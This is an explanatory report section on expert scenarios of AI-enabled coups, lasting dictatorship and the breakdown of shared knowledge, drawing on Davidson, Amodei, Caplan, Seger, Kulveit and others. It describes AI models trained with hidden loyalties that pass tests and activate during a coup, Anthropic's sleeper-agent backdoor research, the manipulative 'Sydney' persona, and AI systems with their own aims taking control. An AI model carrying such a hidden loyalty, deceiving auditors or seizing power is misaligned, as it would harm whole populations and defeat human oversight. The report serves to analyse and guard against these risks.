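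## The expert scenario of an AI-enabled seizure of power

A recording of a police beating can change a country because soldiers, officials and other police officers see it, and some may stop obeying orders. Some researchers worry that AI could make their obedience unnecessary. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over an established democracy. The report considers future AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work. The people it says might seize power include heads of AI companies, presidents and generals.

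### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Every ruler so far has needed many soldiers and police to carry out orders, officials to run the state, and workers to keep the economy going. In August 1991 a group of Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, where the coup's opponents had gathered, and the plot collapsed on the third day. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers voted the decree down within three hours, and a special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag them out of the building.

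A simple calculation shows why refusal is such an obstacle. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, each 90% likely to obey, who decide independently. The chance that all of them obey is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

If machines take over the work of 15 of them, the plotter needs only the other five to cooperate, and the chance of success rises to 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. Real commanders watch what the others do, and a plot can survive a few refusals, so the exact figures mean little. But replacing some of the people could matter long before machines could replace them all.

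Davidson thinks the same dependence helped democracy to spread. According to *Highlights*, 80,000 Hours' notes on an interview with him, industrial countries needed educated and empowered citizens to use new technology and stay competitive, and advanced AI could reverse that. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union are partial counterexamples, since they also needed engineers and got them without giving anyone much freedom. But those regimes still had to keep enough people cooperating, which a government whose machines did the work and the fighting would not have to do.

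### How a small group could take over

A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only him. Armies have their own reasons to automate, because machines react faster than people and rival armies will be automating too. Somebody then has to decide whose orders the machines follow. If they follow whoever is at the top of the chain of command, a president can order them to close the legislature, and no officer will be in a position to refuse. Davidson and colleagues point out that he wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the rest of the forces stood aside.

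The head of an AI company commands no army, but he could have a model trained to serve him in secret. The model would behave normally in every test, the armed forces would buy it, and it would act on its hidden loyalty only when the coup began. If AI by then did most of the work of building new AI, the model could also train its successors to be loyal to him, and very few people would have to know.

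Researchers have shown that part of this is possible. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and one kind made the models better at hiding it. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple test of the models' internal activity could almost always detect when the bad behaviour was about to start. But they had planted the trigger themselves, while an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty wouldn't know what the trigger was or whether one existed. On the other hand, inserting a flaw on cue is far simpler than helping somebody seize a country.

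Either kind of usurper would benefit from exclusive access to the strongest AI. The leaders of a company or a government project could keep its best system for their own use, perhaps citing security, and have it design weapons, plan strategy, hack computers and persuade people. Few organisations can afford to build the most advanced models, and Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs or government mergers to reduce the number further. They also expect the leading project to extend its lead once AI can do AI research, because the best system would then be the best at improving itself. This route to a coup requires more capable AI than any other. The group would still have to win over, hack or build some armed force, because advice and software alone can't hold a capital city.

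Any of these plotters would have to trust the AI. A reader commenting on an online version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who relies on AI to seize power can't easily use people to keep it in check, so a system with its own aims could take over instead. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it would have less effect on one who expected a rival to move first.

### Rules against coups

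Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to forbid their models to help anyone with a coup, including the companies' own executives. They recommend that companies audit models for hidden loyalties and share their strongest systems with several independent bodies, so that no small group has sole access. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the companies that build it, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's model would give whoever it serves control over only some of those systems.

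An AI that refused illegal orders would be doing what the KGB officers did in Moscow, and a government may not want to buy one, as the Pentagon's complaints about Claude's refusals suggest. The Pentagon has a point, because a company that decides what an army's AI will refuse has some control over that army, and the head of such a company is one of the people who could seize power in this scenario. A law that listed what military AI must refuse would be better than leaving the decision to either side, because neither the president nor the supplier could change it alone. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the model in the drone was the one the law described.

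### What has ended dictatorships

A successful coup doesn't produce authoritarian lock-in by itself, since most dictatorships have ended. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) attributes more than 100 million civilian deaths to the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century, but argues that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used the rest to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. A ruler with machines for servants would have less reason to change people this way. His regime might be much milder than Stalin's, or it might neglect people it had no use for, but either kind would be hard for them to remove.

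Revolt from below plays little part in the cases Caplan discussed in a 2005 post for the economics website Econlib. Hitler's Reich lost a war, while new leaders in the Soviet Union and China relaxed the system they had inherited, as Deng Xiaoping did after Mao's death. Caplan therefore calls succession the key to a regime's survival. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, part of an online book club, a reader summarizes Caplan as blaming a loss of nerve among Soviet rulers after Stalin, ending with Gorbachev.

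Rival states make it harder for a totalitarian regime to keep its future leaders loyal. If it lets them study how freer countries do things, they also see how people there live, and some lose faith in the system. The regime can prevent this by cutting them off from the outside world, but then it falls dangerously behind in technology and arms.

| What has ended or softened dictatorships | What could remove it |
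|---|---|
| Defeat in war | One state gets so far ahead in AI that no other can fight it, or a world government leaves no other state |
| Successors who relax the system | The ruler lives much longer, screens his heirs, or leaves AI that goes on enforcing his aims |
| The example of freer countries | No freer country is left, or AI does the research, so nobody has to go abroad to learn |
| Refusal and revolt at home | Surveillance finds opponents early, and machines replace the soldiers who might refuse |

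Caplan suggested genetic screening. In a passage he quotes in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, he notes that political orientation is partly inherited, so a regime could test people's genes instead of searching for sceptical thoughts. AI may offer a simpler method. Finnveden and two colleagues argued in 2022 that an AI could preserve a ruler's aims for a very long time, because engineers can store exact copies and compare them to catch any drift. The regime would then not depend on an heir who might lose his nerve. The argument depends on the ruler getting his aims into the AI correctly, which no one yet knows how to guarantee.

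Caplan's 5% estimate for a lasting world dictatorship, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), comes with conditions attached. If the number of independent countries doesn't fall in the next thousand years, his estimate drops to 0.1%. If it falls to one, it rises to 25%. These figures limit how likely he can think a single world state is:

25% × (chance of a single state) ≤ 5%, so the chance of a single state ≤ 20%.

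Yet he also writes in the chapter that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means even 50%, his overall estimate should be at least 12.5%. He may have had in mind a loose world government that leaves countries formally independent, but more probably the numbers are only rough, and he says they involve guesswork. He still relies heavily on rival states to limit the risk, which he puts 250 times higher in a world with one country than in a world that keeps all its present ones.

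### Four tools in the same hands

Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), starts from the same point as the Forethought researchers, that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, that there are limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be, and that AI would remove those limits. He is writing about "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could be one or two years away, though possibly much further.

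He describes four tools that someone could use to seize power or keep it:

- Swarms of armed drones, which could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen at home.
- Surveillance that breaks into computer systems, reads everyone's communications and lists those who disagree with the government, even if they have never said so.
- Propaganda from a personal AI that gets to know someone over years and shapes their opinions.
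- Strategic advice, a "virtual Bismarck" that would plan the use of the rest.

Each tool would compensate for weaknesses in the others. Propaganda would keep most people loyal, surveillance would find the exceptions before they could organise, and drones would suppress anyone who resisted openly. The seizure of power might therefore succeed even if one tool worked poorly, but the danger would still depend on how well each one worked.

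The evidence for surveillance is fairly good, since language models can already read a whole population's messages at a modest cost. Inferring disloyalty that people have never expressed is much harder, and with so few real dissenters it would produce many false alarms. Amodei's claim about propaganda is the weakest. He thinks a personal AI could probably brainwash many or even most people, and cites people with AI girlfriends and "AI psychosis", in which people lose touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots. These cases show that a chatbot can strongly influence some people. The persuasion experiments found far smaller effects, but they don't refute him because nobody has tested an AI that talks to the same people for years. Drones already matter a lot in Ukraine, but Amodei acknowledges that they aren't yet fully autonomous.

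His list of possible culprits begins with the Chinese Communist Party, which combines strong AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come next. They normally have safeguards against turning the army or the intelligence services on their own people, but a government might get round these because AI needs so few operators. Then come undemocratic countries with large data centres, followed by AI companies, which have the models, the expertise and daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. The companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but he thinks they could use their products to brainwash their customers. Davidson and colleagues worry more about company leaders, largely because hidden loyalties would let a company use the state's own infrastructure.

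Amodei has a commercial interest in some of his positions. He wants the United States to stop selling chips to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and he defends selling AI to Western armies and intelligence services, which Anthropic does. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accused Anthropic of stoking fears to limit competition. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race as a force of nature when leaders like him choose to run it. These are good reasons to doubt his remedies and his ranking of the culprits, but weaker reasons to doubt the mechanism, because researchers who don't run an AI company describe it in much the same way and he includes companies like his own among the threats.

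### Watching people and no longer needing them

Put in the same form as the public's surveillance chain, the experts' scenario has these steps:

1. AI takes over much of the work of soldiers, officials and workers.
2. One person or a small group gains control of that AI, openly, through a hidden loyalty, or by keeping the strongest systems for themselves.
3. They seize power, and nobody whose help they need can refuse.
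4. They stay in power because AI removes the causes that ended earlier dictatorships.

The surveillance chain begins with watching people, but in the experts' version most of the surveillance comes at step 4, after the takeover, as one of the means of staying in power. The usurper might not run the state at the start.

In East Germany, good information did not save a government that was no longer willing to use force, or no longer sure that its men would. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition, but on 9 October 1989 some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig anyway, and the armed forces waiting in the city didn't attack them. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

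Surveillance on its own works by making people afraid, so it can fail when enough of them stop being afraid. Courage would help much less in the experts' scenario, because drones would follow orders that soldiers might refuse, and a general strike wouldn't stop an economy that ran without the strikers. The surveillance chain is most likely to break at the point of punishment, when police officers, judges or juries refuse to cooperate. Step 1 of the experts' scenario takes many of those people out of the process, which explains, as the surveillance chain alone can't, how the public's scenario could become permanent.

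Mass surveillance and an AI-enabled seizure of power call for different defences. A strict privacy law would make dissenters harder to find but do nothing about an army of machines loyal to one man. Restricting whose orders military AI obeys would do little to help people in Xinjiang, because the authorities there had plenty of officials and police willing to carry out orders.

### Whether AI would spread power instead

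Many people expect AI to weaken rulers. Anyone can download a capable model, and dissidents can use it to get round censorship, journalists to search leaked files, and small parties to campaign as well as large ones. On this reasoning, wider access to AI makes everyone safer. Caplan makes a similar case about cheap genetic screening for personality. He puts the risk of totalitarianism at 5%, but lowers it to 3% if screening becomes available and parents are left to choose, and raises it to 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

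Amodei replies that people can defend themselves against AI only with AI of comparable power. A citizen with one model on a laptop could not hold off a government that runs millions of copies of a better one. The outcome therefore depends largely on how far the leader gets ahead. Suppose one project starts with twice the capability of its nearest rival. If both double their capability every six months, the leader will still have twice as much after two years, but if being ahead lets it double every three months, it will have 32 times as much. Amodei fears such a runaway lead because each generation of AI can help to build the next. Rivals may also copy the leader's methods or steal its models, which would narrow the gap. Nobody has seen enough AI-driven research to know which effect would be stronger.

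Even an equal share of AI wouldn't restore people's power to refuse. Workers can bargain with a state because it needs their labour and taxes, and having a good chatbot doesn't make the state need them more. AI could still strengthen them in other ways, such as by helping them organise or expose a plot while a few honest officers could still stop it.

### Institutions and rival states

Would-be dictators have to get past courts, legislatures, rival agencies and the press. Armies also test new equipment for years, and a general whose job depends on soldiers has a strong reason to delay replacing them. Davidson and colleagues answer that competition with other countries could rush the process, and that tests may not catch a hidden loyalty. This is plausible for a country that believes it's losing an arms race, but less convincing for one with time to spare. Much of the danger in their account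 comes from how fast they expect AI to improve.

Permanent rule over the world would be much harder to achieve. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* ranks the problem below the most urgent ones because it would take several unlikely steps. The regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, by conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. It would then have to eliminate resistance at home and its foreign competitors, several of which have nuclear weapons.

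Amodei isn't sure that the nuclear deterrent would hold. He suggests that powerful AI might find and strike missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that none of this may be feasible, and he offers no evidence that it is. His stronger argument is that a government might take over another country with surveillance and propaganda alone, so that there was never a clear moment at which a nuclear threat would make sense. Influence operations have so far achieved little on that scale, but a deterrent depends on having something definite to respond to.

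Rival states might also survive without freeing anyone. Amodei imagines the world split into autocratic blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where none can conquer the others and each represses its own people. Caplan's argument gives reason to doubt that such a world would be stable if at least one bloc stayed free, because its example would unsettle the others' future leaders. If every bloc were an autocracy, they would still be rivals, but there would be no free society to set that example.

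### The danger in the remedy

Fear of a coup could itself help someone concentrate power. A government might say that AI is too dangerous to leave to private companies, merge their projects into one and restrict access to a few trusted officials. That would create the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Caplan saw the same danger in international politics, arguing in a 2008 Econlib post that turning to world government to manage catastrophic risks could lead to totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. In 80,000 Hours' summary of his argument, leaders facing a grave danger might band together and surveil their populations.

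Davidson and colleagues try to avoid this by dividing control through several suppliers, outside auditors and shared access to the strongest systems. But the more people can use a system that designs weapons or breaks into computers, the more likely one of them is to misuse it. Protecting models from theft is also easier when fewer people have access. A workable compromise would probably give several bodies the power to inspect a system and veto its use, without giving each of them a copy to run as it liked.

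Amodei's proposals lean further towards concentration. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to gain predominance in powerful AI, contain the autocracies and limit how they use it. He also wants hard limits on what those democracies may do at home, including a ban on mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he admits that some of the dangers he describes are in tension with each other. If the limits failed after the coalition succeeded, no outside power would be strong enough to oppose it, and by Caplan's reasoning its future leaders would lack one of the main influences that made earlier rulers relent.

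## Expert accounts of a slow breakdown of shared knowledge

Several researchers have described how a society could lose control of its future without anyone plotting to seize power, partly because people gradually lose the ability to find out what is going on. These are the expert accounts closest to the public's fear of information collapse. Most of these researchers worry more about what confused people would fail to do than about the confusion itself.

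### Epistemic security

In 2020 researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), the Alan Turing Institute and a British defence laboratory published *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*. They define epistemic security as a society's ability to avert threats to the processes that produce and spread reliable information. Elizabeth Seger, the lead author, and her colleagues focus mainly on crises, because a democracy can't deal with a pandemic or climate change unless large numbers of people cooperate.

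They held workshops on invented crises to find where a response might break down. The table lists what a response needs. The failures in its three middle rows come from their list of weaknesses, and the other two rows complete the sequence.

| What a society needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Somebody finds out what is happening | Censorship or lack of money stops researchers and reporters |
| The finding reaches people | Media compete for attention, so an exciting falsehood beats a dull report |
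| People can tell that it is reliable | New technology makes it harder to judge a source |
| People change their minds when the evidence does | Close-knit groups reject whatever challenges their views |
| Enough people act together in time | Groups act on different accounts of the facts |

Deepfakes do the most damage in the third row of the table. The fourth row shows why better science isn't enough. In *Exploring epistemic security*, published in International Security Journal, Seger accepts that good information is easier to obtain than ever but says people also have to respond to it.

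Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, makes an argument about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) that would hold even if shared knowledge weren't getting worse. She thinks that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising, because it depends on the crises the society faces. Vaccination shows how this could work. If each patient infects R other people when nobody is immune, an outbreak shrinks once more than 1 − 1/R of the population is immune. With a vaccine that protects 90% of those who take it, the share of people who must take it is

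(1 − 1/R) ÷ 0.9.

The share of people who must be vaccinated to stop a disease is 56% when R is 2 and 89% when R is 5. A country where 15% of people refuse vaccines can therefore stop the slower-spreading disease but not the faster one, even though its people are equally distrustful in both cases.

Some crises also leave little time for correction. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes an imagined run on British banks, with queues at cash machines while false reports and deepfakes spread online. Even a sound bank can fail if enough customers withdraw their money at once, so a false rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail, and a correction the next morning wouldn't reopen it.

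### Small harms that add up

Most writing on AI and existential risk has been about sudden disasters. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls these decisive risks. In a typical example, an AI far more capable than people pursues a goal that leads it to wipe them out. In what she calls an accumulative risk, smaller harms wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

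Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. People censor themselves because they are being watched. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People who have learned to distrust what they hear resist efforts to restore order, governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

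The deepfakes in this story matter in the weeks after the blackout, when a society with more trust might have repaired the grid and calmed the markets. They have no part in the blackout itself. Kasirzadeh argues that nobody who studied deepfakes, unemployment or computer security separately would have seen the danger.

She offers the story as a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how likely such a sequence of events is. The least convincing part is the idea that the collapse would be permanent, since civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does support her point that disruption can spread across the world, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the disruption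 would last.

### How disinformation and inequality feed each other

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) examines more closely how such harms would interact. A polycrisis is a set of crises that do more damage together than they would separately. Bales, an Oxford philosopher, breaks his model into three claims: AI will cause several different harms, these harms will make each other much worse, and together they will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

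Disinformation and concentrated wealth are the clearest pair. AI could concentrate wealth by replacing workers, or by raising the income of company owners relative to wage earners. Those who lose out become alienated, which he suggests could make them easier to deceive. Disinformation then makes it harder for them to agree on a remedy, such as breaking up monopolies, so wealth and power become more concentrated. Meanwhile the rich, who have the most influence, can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities, so they notice less of the damage and have less reason to repair it.

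How much a loop like this matters depends on its strength. Suppose that every unit of harm leads, by way of the other problem, to a further r units. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − r), as long as r is below 1.

If r is 0.5, the loop doubles the original harm. If r is 0.9, it multiplies the harm by ten, and if r is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Bales notes that loops are most worrying when the effect fades slowly or not at all. Nobody has measured r for disinformation and inequality, so we can't tell from the existence of a loop whether the result would be a nuisance or a disaster.

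He sees three ways a polycrisis could become permanent. A small group could gain extreme power, people could hand over most decisions to competing AI systems, or an AI could seize control of a society too disorganised to stop it. In his model, a polycrisis could therefore lead to the takeovers that Davidson and colleagues describe.

Bales argues that a catastrophic polycrisis is plausible enough to study, not that it is inevitable or even more likely than not. He compares his approach to that of NASA engineers, who examine how a mission might fail without predicting that it will. He also leaves out most of the benefits of AI, including its use to detect disinformation, because he wants to understand the worst futures. This is a sensible way to look for dangers, but the paper is not a forecast. Bales acknowledges that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on election results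 so far.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state because companies, governments and individuals keep choosing AI over people. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition between ideas, in which harmful ideas have always been limited by their need for living believers. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could weaken that limit, because an idea could spread among machines whatever it did to people. Machines could also produce new conspiracy theories and propaganda faster than people could learn to recognise them. Societies took years to become wary of spam and addictive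 social media, a process Kulveit and colleagues compare to developing antibodies.

Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts ended up in the training data for new models. Later models from other companies could take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

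Depending on AI for news and explanation threatens shared knowledge even if nothing the AI says is fake. Each person might be better informed than before, but people as a whole could lose their influence over what everyone hears. At the extreme, people would become resources in cultural battles between AI systems, barely able to follow what was happening.

Something similar could happen in politics. States have needed taxpayers as well as soldiers and officials, which gave governments a reason to keep people educated and productive. Governments funded mainly by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to respond to them less, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way. AI could also draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to understand. Elections could continue, but voters would struggle to criticise decisions that nobody could explain to them.

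Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if AI floods a country with propaganda, its citizens may want the government to regulate what people can publish. That would give the government great power over how citizens understand the world, just as it was coming to need them less.

Most of the evidence is historical comparisons and arguments about incentives. By the researchers' own figures, workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century, so the main process they fear had not shown up there when they wrote. Their argument is about what would happen if AI could do nearly all the work people do, which no earlier technology could.

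### From distrust to a failed response

In each of these accounts, people first come to doubt evidence, and eventually society can no longer protect itself. In a pandemic, this would happen in four steps.

| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI fakes make people doubt genuine information | Experiments, which find small effects |
| Doubt leads people to reject health advice | An experiment with ordinary misinformation |
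| Rejecting the advice lets the disease spread | Epidemiology, and comparisons between countries |
| The society never recovers | None |

The trust experiments described earlier and evidence from outside the laboratory both support the first link only weakly. The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with contributions from more than a hundred specialists. It concludes that AI-written content can be as persuasive as human writing in experiments, but that the use of AI for manipulation in the real world, though documented, is not widespread. It adds that such use may increase as AI improves.

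Evidence for the second link comes from an experiment in September 2020, in which Sahil Loomba and colleagues showed people in Britain and the United States either false or accurate posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Among those who had said beforehand that they would definitely take a vaccine, the share still saying so was about six percentage points lower after the false posts than after the accurate ones. The experiment measured people's intentions shortly after they had read specific falsehoods, so it doesn't show that a general doubt about videos or news would have the same effect.

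Comparisons between countries support the third link. In a 2022 *Lancet* study, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared 177 countries and territories. Those where people trusted the government and each other more had fewer COVID-19 infections, while official scores for pandemic preparedness were not clearly linked to infection rates. Trusting countries differ from others in many ways, so the researchers couldn't prove that trust was the cause. According to CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis*, misinformation about cures and face coverings made it harder to organise a united response. This judgement is plausible but not based on measurement.

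Nothing supports the last link. COVID-19 killed millions amid a great deal of misinformation, and societies survived it. A much deadlier disease would be a harder test, but it would also be harder to deny once people's neighbours were dying.

Doubt could also help someone seize power, and one real case comes close. In January 2019 soldiers in Gabon tried to overthrow President Ali Bongo, but their coup failed within hours. A week earlier, he had appeared in a New Year video that some opponents took for a deepfake. Experts who examined the video found no sign of manipulation. Bongo had suffered a stroke, and the soldiers said the address had strengthened doubts about his ability to govern. Those doubts may have been more about his health than about whether the video was real.

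Doubt could also slow a coup's opponents. During South Korea's martial law crisis, the opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, first saw the president's announcement on YouTube and thought it had to be a deepfake, as he later told CNN. He soon found out it was real and headed for the National Assembly. His mistake delayed him only briefly because he could quickly check the news elsewhere. In a country where the plotters controlled the broadcasters, or had spread fake announcements for weeks beforehand, people might need much longer to learn the truth.

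### The case against an epistemic apocalypse

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks that the fear of information collapse rests on a mistake about why people could ever trust recordings. He mainly argues against another philosopher, Regina Rini. In her view, watching a video is like seeing an event for yourself, which makes video an "epistemic backstop". People can use it to check what others say, and knowing that a camera may be running encourages everyone to be honest. Once deepfakes are common, she argues, viewers have to trust whoever made a video, just as they have to trust a speaker.

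Habgood-Coote replies that viewers have always had to trust people. Someone reading a thermometer relies on the unknown people who designed, made and looked after it, and someone looking at a news photograph likewise relies on a profession that punishes faking. He cites the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who noticed that people still trusted photographs after digital editing made them easy to alter, because newsrooms treat such alterations as misconduct. Deepfakes break rules that people already broke by cutting footage misleadingly or putting new captions on old pictures. They therefore make video somewhat less reliable, but don't change what kind of evidence it is.

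Earlier cases of fakery support his view. In 1869, after a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts went on trial, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" Two years later, Eugène Appert faked pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, the city's short-lived revolutionary government, by photographing actors and replacing their heads with those of real revolutionaries. He sold the results as prints and postcards. Film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War of 1898. Newspaper pictures became more reliable once press photographers, like reporters before them, built a professional reputation for accuracy and made "faker" an insult.

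If a social change solved the earlier problem, he argues, better detection software may not be the most important remedy now. He suggests making it shameful to spread deepfakes, removing the tools and forums that support them, and addressing the reasons people distrust the media. He also thinks the worst harm often doesn't depend on deception. Fake pornography degrades women even when everyone knows it is fake, and racist propaganda can work the same way. He expects readers to think he is saying that deepfakes don't matter, and explicitly rejects that interpretation.

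Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a related objection to Kasirzadeh and to Kulveit and colleagues. He says the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, as if no one would organise against a slide towards catastrophe. Historically, people have fought over new technology, regulated it and sometimes turned against it. In a small example, OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract within days of a public outcry. He also expects the fear of advanced AI to cause upheavals of its own, possibly before the technology arrives.

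He is right about the emphasis of both accounts but slightly overstates his criticism. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and protest, which they think will weaken as employers stop needing workers and governments get better at predicting unrest. The disagreement is over whether people will organise while they still have the power to do so.

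### Replies to the sceptics

Some philosophers think that fakes can undermine people's knowledge even when their beliefs are true. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Problems of Safe Belief* uses a well-known thought experiment in which a driver admires a real barn in a district full of painted barn fronts. His belief that it is a barn is true, but only by luck. Similarly, a person who believes a genuine video could easily have been watching a deepfake. Habgood-Coote answers this well for established news organisations, because a viewer who relies on their checks isn't merely lucky. The barn argument is much stronger for clips from unknown accounts, where many people now come across videos.

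His account of the technology is also outdated. He wrote that convincing deepfakes needed large sets of images, skilled operators and often a good impersonator, and he mocked a fake of Ukraine's president whose head sat off-centre on his neck. The video generators of 2025 removed most of those requirements. It is less clear how much this matters, since Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, argues that whether people believe a fake doesn't necessarily depend on its technical quality. The badly made Slovak recording fits this view.

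A more serious problem is that the old remedy may not work again. Newspapers could sack photographers who faked pictures, which gave photographers who wanted to keep working a reason to be honest. Someone posting anonymously has no such employer and can start again under another name. The earlier change also took years, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to create new forms of deception faster than people can adjust.

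The sceptics and the people who warn about epistemic security agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Habgood-Coote thinks trust in recordings depends on institutions and shared rules, and Seger's work is about protecting the processes that such institutions support. If Habgood-Coote is right, a society with a strong press and honest officials could cope with very good fakes, while one without them could be in trouble even if the fakes were crude.

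### A cause of other disasters

Experts in this field seldom treat the breakdown of shared knowledge as a final catastrophe in itself. Seger argues that it makes a society less able to handle pandemics and other emergencies. In Bales's model, it is one of four ways a society loses its ability to respond, alongside social unrest, exhausted institutions and indifferent elites.

Confusion about public affairs leaves much everyday knowledge intact. People who can't agree on who won an election can still agree on whether the shops have bread and the trains are running. They can also rebuild public knowledge, as newspapers did after the fakes of the nineteenth century.

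In *Verification, deliberation, accountability*, Eliot Higgins argues that democracies without epistemic security hollow out and eventually collapse. Even then, the lasting harm would depend on what replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to describing a permanent loss. In their extreme case, machines would shape culture so thoroughly that people could no longer correct it. But they expect the loss to become irreversible because the economy and the state would be failing at the same time as culture.

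A cause of other disasters can matter a great deal without appearing in any list of them. Suppose that a society faces five grave crises in a century, and that each has a 2% chance of ending in a catastrophe from which it never recovers. The chance of at least one such catastrophe is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

If confusion about the facts raises the risk in each crisis to 4%, the total risk rises to about 18.5%. A historian would probably name a pandemic or a coup as the cause, even though the confusion had nearly doubled the total risk.

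## How experts rate these risks, beside the public's ranking

Researchers have asked specialists to rate both confusion about the facts and concentrated power as dangers in their own right, though confusion may do harm mainly by making other disasters worse. The most detailed ratings come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study that ran in late 2025 and appeared in June 2026. Its 272 panellists rated power concentration as nearly as serious a risk over the next five years as AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

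### The panel and its three rounds

The researchers, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited specialists from 37 countries. Panellists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk. About 45% of those who named their employer worked at universities and only 4% at companies building the most advanced AI. About 79% lived in Europe or North America, and 68% were men. The researchers approached 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 took part. The others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer to rate the dangers of AI are probably more worried than their colleagues.

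Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two bank employees are among the paper's many authors. The researchers say the bank did not influence the results. The bank has an obvious interest in fraud and cyberattacks, but little reason to care how a panel ranks power concentration against misinformation.

In September 2025 the panellists rated 24 risks and could explain their ratings. In October they saw how everyone else had answered, read the anonymous explanations and could change their ratings. They did the same in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds. Panellists rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the groups were much smaller than 272. Eighty people claimed expertise in power centralization, 71 in false information, 96 in disinformation and influence, and 112 in the loss of consensus reality.

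### What counts as catastrophic

For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. At each level, the scale described ten kinds of harm, four of which are relevant to the scenarios in this report.

| Level | Deaths | Democracy | Harmful content | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | None | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Hate speech, false stories reaching thousands | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
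| Substantial | 1 to 99 | Systematic voter suppression | Incitement to violence | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | Authoritarian takeover | Nationwide disinformation, mass radicalisation | Widespread surveillance |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Global breakdown of truth and trust | Total surveillance state |

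A surveillance state and an information collapse both count as catastrophes even if nobody dies. A coup in a single country would normally count only as severe, even if it were disastrous for the people living there.

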